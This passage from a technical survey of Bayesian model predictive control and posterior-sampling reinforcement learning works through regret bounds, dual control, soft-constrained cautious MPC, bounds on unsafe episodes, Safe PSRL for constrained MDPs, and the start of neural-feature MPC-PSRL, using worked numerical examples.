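1. draws $\theta_e$, which covers both the dynamics and the cost, from the posterior;
2. measures the state at every step, solves the planning problem with $\theta_e$ and applies the first action of the plan;
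3. adds the episode's states, actions and costs to the data and updates the posterior.

At step $t$, the planning problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{\tau-1}}\quad & \sum_{k=t}^{\tau-1}\Big(\ell(x_k,u_k;\theta_e)+c_1\varepsilon_k+c_2\varepsilon_k^2\Big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_t=\text{measured state},\\
& x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k;\theta_e),\\
& g(x_k)\le\varepsilon_k,\quad \varepsilon_k\ge0,\\
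& u_k\in\mathcal U .
\end{aligned}
$$

The plan runs to the end of the episode, so it gets one step shorter at each time step. For long tasks, the controller can use a shorter horizon that moves forward at each step. The predictions leave out the noise, and the controller uses no tube or terminal safe set. A plan always exists because the state constraints are soft.

Bayesian MPC samples a model once per episode, so each step takes no more computation than ordinary MPC. This matters for large systems, where existing solvers already handle problems with 256 states and 32 inputs.

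Replanning corrects some of the error in the sampled model. This happens in the system from the PSRL example, $x_{t+1}=x_t+\theta u_t+w_t$, with a true $\theta$ of 0.8, actions of at most 2 in size and a target of 1, but with ten-step episodes. At each step, the controller applies $(1-x)/\theta_e$ or the nearest allowed action. If the sampled $\theta_e$ is 1 and there is no noise, the state moves from 0 to 0.8, then 0.96, then 0.992.

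With $\theta_e=0.3$, the state alternates between 1.6 and 0 until the episode ends. Every measurement contradicts the sampled model, but the controller keeps it for all ten steps. The controller performs poorly in this episode, but its ten actions of size 2 shrink the standard deviation of $\theta$ from 0.5 to about 0.03, so later samples will be close to 0.8.

### Passive learning and dual control

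Most learning-based MPC is passive. The controller plans with the posterior mean or the most probable parameters, and updates these estimates with whatever data the plan produces. Suppose a new cooling unit and an old one can do the same job. The new unit has a known cost of 1 per episode. The old unit's cost is uncertain, with a prior mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so there is a 37% chance that it costs less than the new one.

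A passive controller compares the means, picks the new unit every time and never learns the old unit's cost. Its average cost over systems drawn from the prior is 0.076 per episode higher than if it knew the old unit's cost. Bayesian MPC samples a cost for the old unit each episode and uses that unit if the sample is below 1, which happens in 37% of episodes. If one episode of use reveals the true cost, the controller takes 2.7 episodes on average to learn it, and from then on uses whichever unit has the lower cost.

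Control engineers have studied this trade-off as dual control since Feldbaum's work of 1960–61. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (2022) states that control actions must both excite the system to obtain new information and use the available information to keep the cost low. A dual controller takes the value of what it will learn into account when it plans. Trying the old unit adds 0.1 to the cost on average, and knowing the unit's cost lowers the cost of every later episode by 0.076, so the trial is worthwhile if at least two more episodes follow.

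The table gives the expected total loss compared with a controller that knows the old unit's cost from the start.

| Controller | 1 episode | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Passive MPC | 0.08 | 7.6 |
| Bayesian MPC | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Dual control | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Bayesian MPC does worst when there is only one episode, because it explores without regard to how much time is left to use the information. It also never takes an action purely to learn. Suppose the controller could pay 0.05 for an inspection that reveals the old unit's cost. A dual controller with 100 episodes ahead would pay for it immediately, but Bayesian MPC never would, because each sampled model treats the unit's cost as already known, so the inspection only adds expense.

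The reason to accept these losses is that planning with one sampled model takes less computation. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Arcari, Hewing and Zeilinger, 2019) describes stochastic dynamic programming as the exact solution to the dual control problem. This method has to plan over the posterior as well as the state, and each possible measurement leads to a different posterior. With ten possible measurements per step, a ten-step plan has to consider ten billion histories. The paper's approximation splits the horizon into a first part that accounts for learning and a second part that only exploits the information gathered by then.

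Some approximate dual methods also guarantee safety. For example, *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) describes a controller for linear systems with bounded disturbances. The controller explores because its objective includes the predicted worst-case cost, and it still satisfies the constraints robustly.

*Episodic Bayesian Optimal Control with Unknown Randomness Distributions* (2023) instead plans with the whole posterior. It minimises the cost averaged over all plausible models, on the grounds that this uses more of the available information than a single sample does. Averaging is a good choice when the controller's actions don't affect which data it receives. In the cooling example, it gives the same decision as the posterior mean, and the controller never tries the old unit.

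### The reference controller

Measuring regret against the same MPC controller with the true $\theta$ lets us use the regret decomposition from PSRL. The decomposition requires $V^{\theta}_{\theta}(x)$ and $V^{\theta_e}_{\theta_e}(x)$ to have the same average, which is true for any fixed rule that turns parameters into a controller, even one that doesn't produce the optimal policy.

The reference controller can be suboptimal, as in the example of a cart near a limit. The action $u$ takes the cart to position $u+w$, where the noise $w$ has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Each metre earns one point, and each metre beyond a limit at 10 metres loses ten points. An MPC controller with the exact model ignores the noise and aims at 10, so the cart overshoots half the time and the expected score is 9.20. Aiming at 9.74 would raise it to 9.65. Regret is measured against the controller that aims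 at 10, so Bayesian MPC has zero regret if it learns to score 9.20.

The regret of an episode can be negative. Suppose the position is $\theta u+w$ and the true $\theta$ is 1. A controller that samples $\theta_e=1.026$ applies $u=9.75$ and scores 9.65, which is 0.45 higher than the reference.

The loss from ignoring noise depends on the problem. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) shows that for smooth problems without constraints, the loss grows with the fourth power of the noise level, so halving the noise cuts the loss to about a sixteenth. With linear dynamics, quadratic cost and independent noise, there is no loss. The paper also shows by example that the fourth-power relationship can fail when there are state constraints. In the cart example, the cost rises sharply at the limit,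 which makes the loss proportional to the noise, so halving the noise only halves the loss. This case is not unusual for Bayesian MPC, which is meant for constrained systems that often run at their limits.

Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, use a stricter benchmark. They compare MPC that has an imperfect model with the optimal infinite-horizon controller, which knows the true system. Their bounds cover the combined effect of model error and a short horizon. The bounds favour a longer horizon when the model is perfect, and can be used to compute an approximately optimal length when it isn't. The analysis leaves out state constraints and random disturbances, and it requires the model to be right about the target state.

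### The regret bound

Many models are linear in their unknown parameters even when the dynamics are nonlinear. Air drag proportional to the square of the speed is an example, with an unknown coefficient multiplying a known function. Suppose the dynamics have $n$ state variables, each predicted by a weighted sum of $p$ features, and the cost is a weighted sum of $p_\ell$ features. The general bound of Osband and Van Roy then gives

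$$\mathrm{CR}(E)=\tilde O\Big(\big(\sigma_\ell\,p_\ell+L\,\sigma\,n\,p\big)\sqrt{\tau E}\Big).$$

Here

- $\tau E$ is the total number of steps. Four times as many episodes double the bound on total regret, so they halve the bound on average regret per episode;
- $p_\ell$ and $np$ count the unknown weights in the cost and the dynamics;
- $\sigma_\ell$ and $\sigma$ are the noise levels of the measured cost and of the dynamics. More noise means that the controller needs more data to pin down each weight;
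- $L$ is the constant from the PSRL analysis that converts errors in the predicted next state into future cost.

Only the second term contains $L$, because an error in the cost parameter affects the estimated cost of the current step, while an error in predicting the next state affects all later steps.

When there is no noise, the expression is zero even though the controller still incurs regret. The full theorem includes another term, which grows with the episode length, the largest value the model can predict and the eluder dimension. This term is needed because the controller has to finish an episode before it can use what it has learned, as with the sample of 0.3 above.

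The theorem also assumes that the dynamics and the cost are bounded, but linear functions are unbounded when the state space is unlimited. Wabersich and Zeilinger defend the assumption by arguing that real systems have finite energy and materials. Flynn and colleagues consider it one of the gaps in earlier analyses of posterior sampling, because Gaussian noise can carry the state arbitrarily far.

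### Similar states with similar futures

The theorem requires a finite $L$, which means that similar states must have similar expected costs from then on. Let $\tilde V_{t+1}(x)$ be the expected cost from step $t+1$ to the end of the episode when the controller plans with $\theta_e$ and the system also follows $\theta_e$. The regularity assumption is that

$$\mathbb E_w\big|\tilde V_{t+1}(x+w)-\tilde V_{t+1}(x'+w)\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x' .$$

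The first Bayesian MPC paper assumed this. A follow-up, *Cautious Bayesian MPC* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020), proves it for linear dynamics $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$ when the constraints are polytopic (given by a finite list of linear inequalities) and the reward is either linear or strictly concave quadratic.

The proof first bounds how quickly the controller's action can change with the state. In problems of this kind, the state space splits into regions with flat sides, and within each region the planned action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. For example, the rule $u=-0.7x$, with the size of $u$ limited to 0.5, has a sloping piece in the middle and a constant piece on each side, and the pieces meet at their edges. The action therefore changes by at most some factor $\bar K$ times the change in the state, where $\bar K$ is 0.7 in this example. With a linear reward, several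 plans can be equally good, so the solver has to choose among them consistently.

Next, take two copies of the system that start in different states and receive the same noise. The noise cancels out of the difference between them, so that

$$\|x_{j+1}-x'_{j+1}\|\le\big(\|A\|+\|B\|\bar K\big)\,\|x_j-x'_j\| .$$

After $j$ steps, the initial gap has grown by at most the $j$th power of the factor in brackets. If the stage cost changes by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of change in the state and action, adding up the steps gives

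$$L=L_\ell\,(1+\bar K)\sum_{j}\big(\|A\|+\|B\|\bar K\big)^{j} .$$

This is finite for any fixed episode length, which completes the proof, but it can be very large. A factor of 1.2 per step compounds to about 38 after 20 steps and 9,100 after 50.

Part of this growth is an artifact of the proof. For the system $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+u_t+w_t$ with the controller $u_t=-0.3\,x_t$, the proof adds 0.9 and 0.3 to get a growth factor of 1.2 per step. But the controller pushes against the state, so the gap between two copies of the system with the same noise is multiplied by 0.6 each step. With $L_\ell=1$ and an episode of 50 steps, the formula gives an $L$ of about 59,000, while the true sensitivity is at most 3.25 for an episode of any length.

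This makes the regret bound loose too. Suppose the noise in the example has standard deviation 0.1, the two coefficients are unknown, and the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, so the regret can't exceed 50 per episode. Ignoring logarithms and constant factors, the bound with $L=59{,}000$ drops below this trivial limit only after about 2.8 million episodes, while the bound with $L=3.25$ is below it from the first episode.

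There is good reason to expect the smaller value in well-behaved systems. *Controllability and Observability Imply Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Dynamic Optimization* (2021) proves that, under controllability and observability, the effect of a disturbance on an optimal plan fades exponentially with distance in time. Roughly, these conditions mean that the inputs can steer every part of the state and that every part affects the cost. Because the result is about plans rather than the system under repeated replanning, it doesn't by itself give a better $L$ for Bayesian MPC. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* (Fan and Ming, 2020) uses a different approach to obtain a constant that grows only linearly with episode length.

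$L$ also depends on the sampled $A$ and $B$. With a Gaussian prior, no single value works for every possible sample, but the theorem of Osband and Van Roy requires only the average of $L$ over the prior. Rare unstable models can dominate that average. If the factor is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.4, its 50th power averages about ten million, compared with 9,100 if the factor is always 1.2.

For the linear case, the follow-up paper gives the dimension factor as $n\sqrt{n(n+m)}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. The dimensions given by Osband and Van Roy yield $n(n+m)$, which is larger by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$ if there are no more inputs than states. This difference is negligible compared with the uncertainty about $L$.

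### When the plan jumps

In a nonlinear system, a small change in the state can lead to a completely different plan. For example, suppose a robot is driving towards an obstacle with a narrow gap on its left and a wide gap on its right. The shortest path goes through the narrow gap if the robot starts slightly left of centre, and through the wide gap if it starts slightly right. At the centre, the two paths are equally long, so the planner, which ignores noise, rates them as equally good. But if noise causes collisions in the narrow gap that add an average of 5 to the cost, the expected cost jumps by 5 at the centre line, and no finite $L$ can describe that jump.

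For nonlinear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove the regularity assumption under two conditions on the planning problem, in addition to smooth dynamics, costs and constraints. Both conditions must hold for all admissible states, parameters and time steps:

- **Linear independence:** the gradients of the constraints that the plan touches must be linearly independent, so that no constraint merely repeats what the others already impose.
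- **Strong second-order condition:** any small change to the plan that these constraints leave open must raise the cost at a positive quadratic rate, so that the optimum is a proper bowl with no flat directions.

If both conditions hold, the optimal plan changes smoothly under small changes in the state. Liu and colleagues treat these conditions as standard, and Gros and Zanon needed similar ones to differentiate an MPC solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that the two conditions are difficult to verify.

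The conditions are also local, so they ensure that each solution moves smoothly with the state but do not stop the planner from switching between solutions. Suppose the planner minimises $(u^2-1)^2-xu$ over $u$, where $x$ is the state. At $x=0$, $u=1$ and $u=-1$ are equally good solutions. The problem has no constraints and the curvature at both solutions is 8, so both conditions hold. But the best action jumps from near −1 to near 1 as $x$ increases through zero. The proof works for a planner that stays with one of the two solutions.

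As in the PSRL analysis, noise in the dynamics smooths such jumps. If the robot's next position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the jump of 5 points becomes a slope of at most 10 points per metre, and $L=10$ is enough for this step. Wabersich and Zeilinger mention this smoothing as a reason their conditions are stricter than necessary.

### The car-trailer and the cooling network

Wabersich and Zeilinger first illustrated the practical efficiency of Bayesian MPC on a simulated car with a trailer. The system is highly nonlinear, and when the car reverses, the trailer swings out to the side unless the driver keeps correcting it. The theorem for nonlinear systems appeared only in the follow-up paper, and its conditions are difficult to verify, so the example supports the algorithm more than the theory.

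The second simulation in *Cautious Bayesian MPC* is much larger and close to the linear theory. The controller runs a grid of 100 cooling units, such as those in a server farm. Each unit has limited cooling power and must stay below 100 degrees. Heat passes between neighbours, so a unit can provide some of its neighbour's cooling. The controller has to minimise total energy use, although the temperature response and the units' efficiency are not known exactly.

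A dense linear model of this network would have about 20,000 unknown weights. Because each temperature depends only on its own unit and at most four neighbours, at most 700 remain. Each unit can also compute its own posterior in closed form and draw its own sample, using only its own data and its neighbours' temperatures.

Over 100 realisations of the network, Bayesian MPC had almost 50% less cumulative regret than MPC with the posterior mean, and neither controller violated a constraint. The gain has the same cause as in the example with two cooling units. Some simulated units were new, with known efficiency, and others were old, with uncertain efficiency that was worse on average. Planning with the posterior mean gave little incentive to try the old units, although some were better than expected.

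The network was therefore a favourable test, because it had hidden savings that only exploration could find. If the old units had all been clearly worse, trying them would have brought little benefit. The simulated networks also came from the same prior that the controller used, as in the Bayesian bound, whereas an engineer with a real plant has to guess the prior. The clean safety record is also specific to this network, since exploration caused extra violations in a drone simulation in the same paper.

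## How often Bayesian MPC breaks its constraints

Bayesian MPC plans with one sampled model per episode. Its regret counts only the task cost, so it can be low even if the agent often violates constraints. In the cautious version, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the planner keep some distance from each limit and add a large penalty for violations to the regret. A bound on this regret then also bounds the number of unsafe episodes.

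### A margin and a price

Scale each state constraint so that it reads $g(x)\le 1$. For a cart that must stay below 10 metres, $g$ is the position divided by 10. For a state $k$ steps ahead, the cautious planner requires

$$g(x_k)\le 1-\delta_k+\varepsilon_k,\qquad \varepsilon_k\ge 0,$$

and adds $c_1\varepsilon_k+c_2\varepsilon_k^2$ to the cost of the plan. The tightening $\delta_k$ is positive and never shrinks along the plan, because predictions tend to get worse further ahead. With $\delta_0=0.1$ and $\delta_5=0.2$, the cart should be below 9 metres now and plan to be below 8 metres in five steps. The slack $\varepsilon_k$ measures how far the plan cuts into this margin. Input constraints stay hard.

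In Bayesian MPC, the designer picks the margin $\delta_0$, whereas tube-based controllers compute theirs from a bound on the model error. Wabersich and Zeilinger give 0.005 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\delta_0$. A sampled model can easily be wrong by more than that, so the margin alone does not guarantee that the system will satisfy its constraints.

The linear term in the penalty matters more than the quadratic one. Suppose each metre of progress earns the cart one point, ignoring the tightening. With a purely quadratic penalty of $5\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the overshoot in metres, the best plan exceeds the limit by 0.1 metres because the penalty for the first few centimetres is almost zero. Raising the penalty to $50\varepsilon^2$ reduces the overshoot to 0.01 metres, but no quadratic penalty eliminates it. A linear penalty of at least one point per metre does, because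 even the first centimetre then loses at least as many points as it earns.

A penalty is called exact if it is large enough that the planner breaks the limit only when it has no other option. Wabersich and Zeilinger take the idea from Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. The linear weight must be at least as large as the gain from moving the limit outwards by one unit, and the designer rarely knows that gain in advance. A very large linear weight can do harm, as an example in Wills and Heath's *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows. Wabersich and Zeilinger mention an alternative that avoids tuning the weights. The planner first finds the smallest slack that makes a plan possible, then fixes that slack and minimises the task objective.

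Like any soft constraint, an exact penalty can't prevent overruns that the sampled model doesn't predict.

### From regret to a count of unsafe episodes

To make such overruns visible in the regret, the cautious version adds the penalty to the expected cost of an episode:

$$V^{\theta}_{\tilde\theta}(x)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{\tau-1}\ell(x_j,u_j)+c_1\varepsilon_j+c_2\varepsilon_j^2\Big],\qquad \varepsilon_j=\max\{0,\;g(x_j)-(1-\delta_0)\}.$$

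The slack $\varepsilon_j$ now refers to the states the real system reaches. It is positive as soon as the state enters the margin, and it equals $\delta_0$ when the state reaches the real limit.

The theorem has two conditions besides those of the regret bound. The controller that knows the true parameters must have an expected slack of zero at every step. And if no single step has a task cost larger than $c_R$ in size, the linear weight must satisfy

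$$c_1\ge\frac{2\tau c_R+c_\delta}{\delta_0}$$

for some $c_\delta>0$ that the designer chooses. With several constraints, this applies to the smallest of their weights.

The proof compares the two controllers over one episode. Suppose the sampled controller has an expected slack of more than $\delta_0$ at some step. It then pays an expected penalty of at least $c_1\delta_0$, while the reference controller pays none. Breaking the limit may have lowered its task cost, but by at most $2c_R$ per step, or $2\tau c_R$ over the episode. Its regret is therefore at least

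$$c_1\delta_0-2\tau c_R\ge c_\delta .$$

If every unsafe episode adds at least $c_\delta$ to the regret, and no other episode lowers it, then at most $\mathrm{CR}(E)/c_\delta$ (rounded up) of the first $E$ episodes can be unsafe.

For episodes of ten steps with $c_R=1$, $\delta_0=0.1$ and $c_\delta=5$, the penalty weight must be at least 250. An unsafe episode then incurs a penalty of at least 25 and gains at most 20 on the task, so it adds at least 5 to the regret. A cumulative regret of 40 therefore allows at most 8 unsafe episodes.

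### What the theorem counts as unsafe

The theorem defines an unsafe episode by an expectation over the noise and the starting state, and the proof needs only the expected slack. An episode can therefore count as safe even when many individual runs break the constraint. Suppose that at some step the cart's position has a mean of 9.8 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The cart is past the 10-metre limit in about a third of runs, but the episode counts as safe because the expected slack is 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1.

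$\mathrm{CR}(E)$ is also an expectation over systems drawn from the prior, so the bound of 8 applies to the expected number of unsafe episodes. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 80 or more could still be as high as 10%.

The reference controller must have zero expected slack, and since slack can't be negative, this means it must never enter the margin. With Gaussian noise, every state has some chance of landing in the margin, so strictly speaking the condition fails. A weaker version of the argument still holds. If the reference controller incurs an expected penalty of $p$ per episode, an unsafe episode still adds at least $c_\delta-p$ to the regret. But because the weight is high, even rare slack can weaken the bound. At a weight of 250, an expected slack of 0.01 per episode gives $p=2.5$ and doubles the bound from 8 to 16.

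The last step of the proof has a more serious gap. It treats the cumulative regret as an upper bound on the regret of the unsafe episodes alone, which is valid if the total regret of the safe episodes is not negative. But a controller with slightly wrong parameters can beat the reference, as the cart did when it aimed a little short of its limit. Suppose 8 of 100 episodes are unsafe and add 5 each to the regret, while the other 92 each do 0.2 better than the reference. The cumulative regret is then 21.6, and the formula gives a bound of 5 unsafe episodes, fewer than the actual 8.

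If safe episodes can beat the reference by up to $b$ each, the correct bound is $(\mathrm{CR}(E)+bE)/c_\delta$, which grows linearly with the number of episodes $E$. In practice, this advantage should shrink as the samples approach the true parameters, because the two controllers then act alike. A bound that grows more slowly than $E$ may therefore be provable, but proving it would require showing how fast $b$ shrinks.

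### Why a higher price cannot bring the count to zero

A larger $c_\delta$ increases the denominator, but it also requires a larger penalty weight $c_1$, which increases the regret bound. The constant $L$ in that bound converts prediction errors into future cost, and because this cost includes the penalty, $L$ grows with $c_1$.

Suppose the penalty dominates $L$, so that the regret bound is proportional to the weight, and suppose the bound is 40 at a weight of 250. With $\tau$, $c_R$ and $\delta_0$ as before, the bounds are as follows.

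| $c_\delta$ | Weight needed | Regret bound | Bound on unsafe episodes, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 40 | 8 |
| 20 | 400 | 64 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 160 | 2 |
| 980 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 1.63 |

The bound stays above 1.6 unsafe episodes however large the penalty is. A smaller margin raises the bound. At $\delta_0=0.005$ and $c_\delta=5$, the weight rises to 5,000 and the bound to 160 unsafe episodes.

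The bound on the number of unsafe episodes also grows as learning continues. Ignoring logarithms, it grows like $\sqrt E$, as the regret bound does, so the bound on the share of unsafe episodes falls like $1/\sqrt E$. If at most 8 episodes are unsafe after 100, at most 80 are unsafe after 10,000, and the limit on the share has fallen from 8% to 0.8%. The last preprint of *Cautious Bayesian MPC* (September 2022; published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2023) gives the rate as $1/E$, as does the earlier version, *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020). At that rate the bound on the number would stay at 8, which does not follow from a regret bound that grows like $\sqrt E$.

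The numbers are much larger for a realistic system, such as $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+u_t+w_t$ with the controller $u_t=-0.3\,x_t$. For this system, the proof's value of $L$ was 59,000 and the true sensitivity was 3.25. We now add the limit $|x|\le 1$, with $\delta_0=0.1$ and $c_\delta=100$, and assume that the penalty doesn't change the controller. Episodes of 50 steps need a penalty weight of 2,000, and the true sensitivity is now about 5,000. Even with this true value, the bound on unsafe episodes exceeds the total number of episodes until about 5,000 episodes have passed. With the proof's formula, this takes almost three trillion episodes. An engineer can treat the theorem as evidence that violations become rarer, but can't use it to predict how many will occur.

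### The drone search

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the cautious controller on a simulated quadrotor that has to find the best place to collect information. The drone's state has ten dimensions, and the controller sets its pitch, roll and vertical acceleration. Strong winds at different altitudes make the dynamics nonlinear. The controller is given the form of the wind model but has to learn its coefficients and where the information is. The reward depends only on the drone's position at the end of each episode.

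The drone must stay above a minimum altitude and within a maximum range. Pitch and roll may not exceed 30 degrees, because the linear part of the model is valid only near hovering.

Across 100 experiments, Wabersich and Zeilinger compared Bayesian MPC with a controller that planned with the posterior mean, recording the largest slack in each episode. Bayesian MPC had larger violations in the first episodes, when its sampled models varied most. Later episodes were safe, and its cumulative regret levelled off. The posterior-mean controller's regret kept growing, probably because it had settled on a mediocre search position and nothing in its planning led it to try others.

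One would expect this pattern from the theorem, but the simulation doesn't test the theorem's numerical bound. The noise is Gaussian, so the reference controller can't have an expected slack of exactly zero. The dynamics are nonlinear, so the regret bound depends on conditions that are hard to verify. The recorded slack also starts at the edge of the margin, so a small positive value isn't yet a violation of the actual constraint.

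The drone's violations came early, so a stricter limit at the start might have prevented some of them. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest this for systems with large initial uncertainty, using a larger $\delta_0$ for a fixed number of training episodes and the normal value afterwards.

### Posterior sampling with a cost budget

Other researchers have combined posterior sampling with constraints in CMDPs, where expected total cost must stay within a budget. Their algorithms work with finite sets of states and actions and compute a policy for every state, without MPC.

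A budget changes the best policy. Suppose a robot can take a fast route through a risky area, at a cost of 1, or a slow route at no cost, and its budget is 0.1. The best policy picks the fast route at random 10% of the time. An MPC controller with the risky area as a state constraint would always take the slow route if it could.

Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find such policies by linear programming. They describe a policy by the fraction of time $\mu(s,a)$ that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. With a sampled table $p$ of transition probabilities, reward $r$, cost $c$ and a budget $d$ per step, the problem is

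$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu\ge0}\quad&\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,\\
&\sum_a\mu(s,a)=\sum_{s',a}\mu(s',a)\,p(s\mid s',a)\ \text{ for every } s,\\
&\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)=1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second constraint requires the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The agent draws a new table whenever it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair. Because the linear program is slow to solve for large tables, Provodin and colleagues also tried a second algorithm, which penalizes the cost and solves an ordinary unconstrained problem. They compared both with three optimistic algorithms in three environments. Posterior sampling did at least as well as the best optimistic algorithm, and in some cases much better.

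A sampled table may not allow any policy that meets the budget, even if the real system does. Bayesian MPC avoids this problem with soft constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) instead assumes that some policy meets the budget by some margin, both in the real system and in the sampled one. This assumption is stricter than an optimistic algorithm needs, because such an algorithm can choose any model in its confidence set, which contains the true model with high probability.

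### Safe PSRL

*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) obtains a stronger bound on violations by tightening the budget. Its algorithm, Safe PSRL, runs in episodes of $\tau$ steps, each with a cost budget $d$. In episode $e$, the target for expected cost is $d-m_e$, where the margin $m_e$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt e$. The agent samples one transition table per episode, as in PSRL, and follows the policy that maximises reward minus a weighted cost under that table.

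The price is proportional to a running total $\lambda_e$, which starts at zero and changes after each episode by

$$\lambda_{e+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_e+\hat C_e+m_e-d\},$$

where $\hat C_e$ is the policy's expected cost in the sampled table. With a budget of 5 and a margin of 0.5, a policy with an expected cost of 7 raises $\lambda$ by 2.5, and one with an expected cost of 3 lowers it by at most 1.5. In Bayesian MPC the designer sets a high price before learning begins. Safe PSRL has to find the right price as it goes.

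The same update drives the proof. It implies $\hat C_e-d\le\lambda_{e+1}-\lambda_e-m_e$. If $C_e$ is the policy's expected cost in the real system, summing over the episodes gives

$$\sum_{e=1}^{E}(C_e-d)\le\sum_{e=1}^{E}(C_e-\hat C_e)+\lambda_{E+1}-\sum_{e=1}^{E}m_e .$$

The first sum on the right is the total error from planning with sampled models. By the PSRL analysis, it grows like $\sqrt E$ on average. Kalagarla and colleagues show that $\lambda_{E+1}$ grows no faster. They choose margins that add up to a multiple of $\sqrt E$ large enough to cancel these two terms. The expected total excess over the budget then stays below a constant, however long the agent learns, while the regret in reward still grows only like $\sqrt E$.

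This requires the algorithm to know a cost $c_0$ below the budget such that every model in the prior has some policy costing at most $c_0$, though it doesn't need to know the policy. The condition has the same purpose as Bayesian MPC's requirement that the reference controller stay out of the margin. Both require the true system to leave some room for caution.

An agent can exceed its budget in many episodes while its total excess stays below a constant, because episodes below the budget offset those above it. An agent that alternates between costs of 9 and 1 with a budget of 5 exceeds the budget in half its episodes, but its total excess is never more than 4. Provodin and colleagues (2022) prevent this offsetting by summing the excess only over steps where the cost exceeds its threshold. But this measure is too strict for the robot that correctly takes the fast route 10% of the time. The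 robot exceeds its budget by 0.9 each time it takes that route, so its total grows forever even though its policy is optimal.

Kalagarla and colleagues tested Safe PSRL on a simulated media stream. A device has a buffer for up to ten data packets and chooses between fast and slow delivery at each of ten steps per episode. It should avoid an empty buffer but use fast delivery at most five times per episode on average. Safe PSRL had much lower regret than DOPE, an optimistic algorithm that starts from a known safe policy and relied on that policy for a long time. Over 400,000 episodes, both algorithms almost always stayed within the limit on fast delivery. Safe PSRL exceeded it in a few early episodes, while its penalty on fast delivery was still rising from zero.

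In the experiment, Kalagarla and colleagues multiplied the theory's margins by 0.05 to avoid excessive caution. Without this change, the margin would still have been about 4 out of a budget of 5 in the last episode. The constant in the theorem is correspondingly large. With eleven buffer levels, two actions and $c_0=1$, its leading term is about 6 million, whereas a device that always used fast delivery would exceed its budget by only 2 million over the whole experiment.

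Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2023) later studied agents that never restart and whose budget applies to the long-run average cost. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, they prove a Bayesian regret bound of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for each cost after $T$ steps, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ bounds the time needed to get from one state to another. Total violations may therefore keep growing, as under Bayesian MPC, but the average violation per step goes to zero.

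*Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents an algorithm that is practical to compute and has near-optimal Bayesian regret. Of the earlier optimistic algorithms it lists, C-UCRL has no constraint violations, but its regret bound grows like $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that bound is about 32,000 after a million steps, compared with 1,000 for a bound that grows like $\sqrt T$. Kalagarla and colleagues note that algorithms with zero or bounded violations have usually needed known dynamics or a known safe policy, or have met the constraint only with high probability.

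| Scheme | States | Constraint | Bound on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious Bayesian MPC | continuous | state limits, in expectation | number of unsafe episodes grows like $\sqrt E$ |
| Safe PSRL | finite | expected cost per episode | total excess stays below a constant, with offsetting |
| Posterior sampling without restarts (2023) | finite | long-run average cost | total excess grows like $\sqrt T$ |

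### Where some failures are acceptable

None of these bounds is suitable for a system in which one violation can kill someone, such as a car in traffic or a drone above a crowd. Other MPC schemes keep the agent safe in every episode, but *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) notes that many of them do not guarantee optimal performance. Accepting a few failures makes sense when each is minor and reversible and the system can start again afterwards.

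The media stream meets these conditions, because using too much fast delivery only costs money. A server farm can meet them too, if its temperature limit is well below the point where hardware is damaged and its machines slow down when they get too hot. A chemical plant may be able to discard a bad batch, if the constraint is on product quality and not vessel pressure. The drone that would be dangerous over a crowd could learn in a netted hall, where it would land softly if it broke the altitude limit.

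In such cases, the engineer can place the constraint some distance before the real hazard, and the proof for Bayesian MPC suggests how far. In the ten-step example, an episode with an expected slack of $s$ has a regret of at least $250\,s-20$. If the regret is 40, $s$ is at most 0.24, of which 0.1 is the margin. On average, the cart then goes at most 1.4 metres past its 10-metre limit. Unlike a wall at 10.5 metres, a wall at 12 metres would leave some room for noise.

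## MPC-PSRL and regret bounds for neural and Gaussian process models

In Bayesian MPC, the designer must choose the model's features, such as the square of the speed for air drag. For a robot arm that pushes objects across a table, there is no obvious list of features. Fan and Ming, in the 2021 version of their paper, use a neural network to learn the features. Like Bayesian MPC, their algorithm, MPC-PSRL, then samples one model per episode and plans with it using MPC, but it does not include constraints.

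### Learned features, Bayesian weights

A neural network processes its input in layers. The last hidden layer turns the state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(x,u)$, and the output is a weighted sum of these numbers. Fan and Ming train one network to predict how the state changes over a step and another to predict the reward. They keep only the features and fit the output weights again by Bayesian linear regression, with the same formulas as for the cart's brakes. After each episode, the algorithm

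1. retrains both networks on all the data so far;
2. recomputes the features of every recorded state and action;
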